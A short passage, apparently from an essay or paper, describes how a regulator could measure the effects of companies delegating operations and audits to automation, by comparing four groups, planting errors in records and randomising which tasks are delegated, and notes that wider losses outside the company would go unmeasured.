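The task is more manageable for two delegations in one kind of organisation. The audit example has only four values, and a regulator could estimate them by comparing four groups of similar companies: those that had delegated only operations, only the audit, both, or neither. It could plant errors in their records and count how many the staff found and corrected. Companies that automate their audits probably differ in other ways from those that don't, so the regulator would ideally persuade some companies to choose at random which tasks to delegate first. The results would still leave out wages, elections and everything else outside the company, where Kulveit and colleagues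 expect much of the loss to occur.
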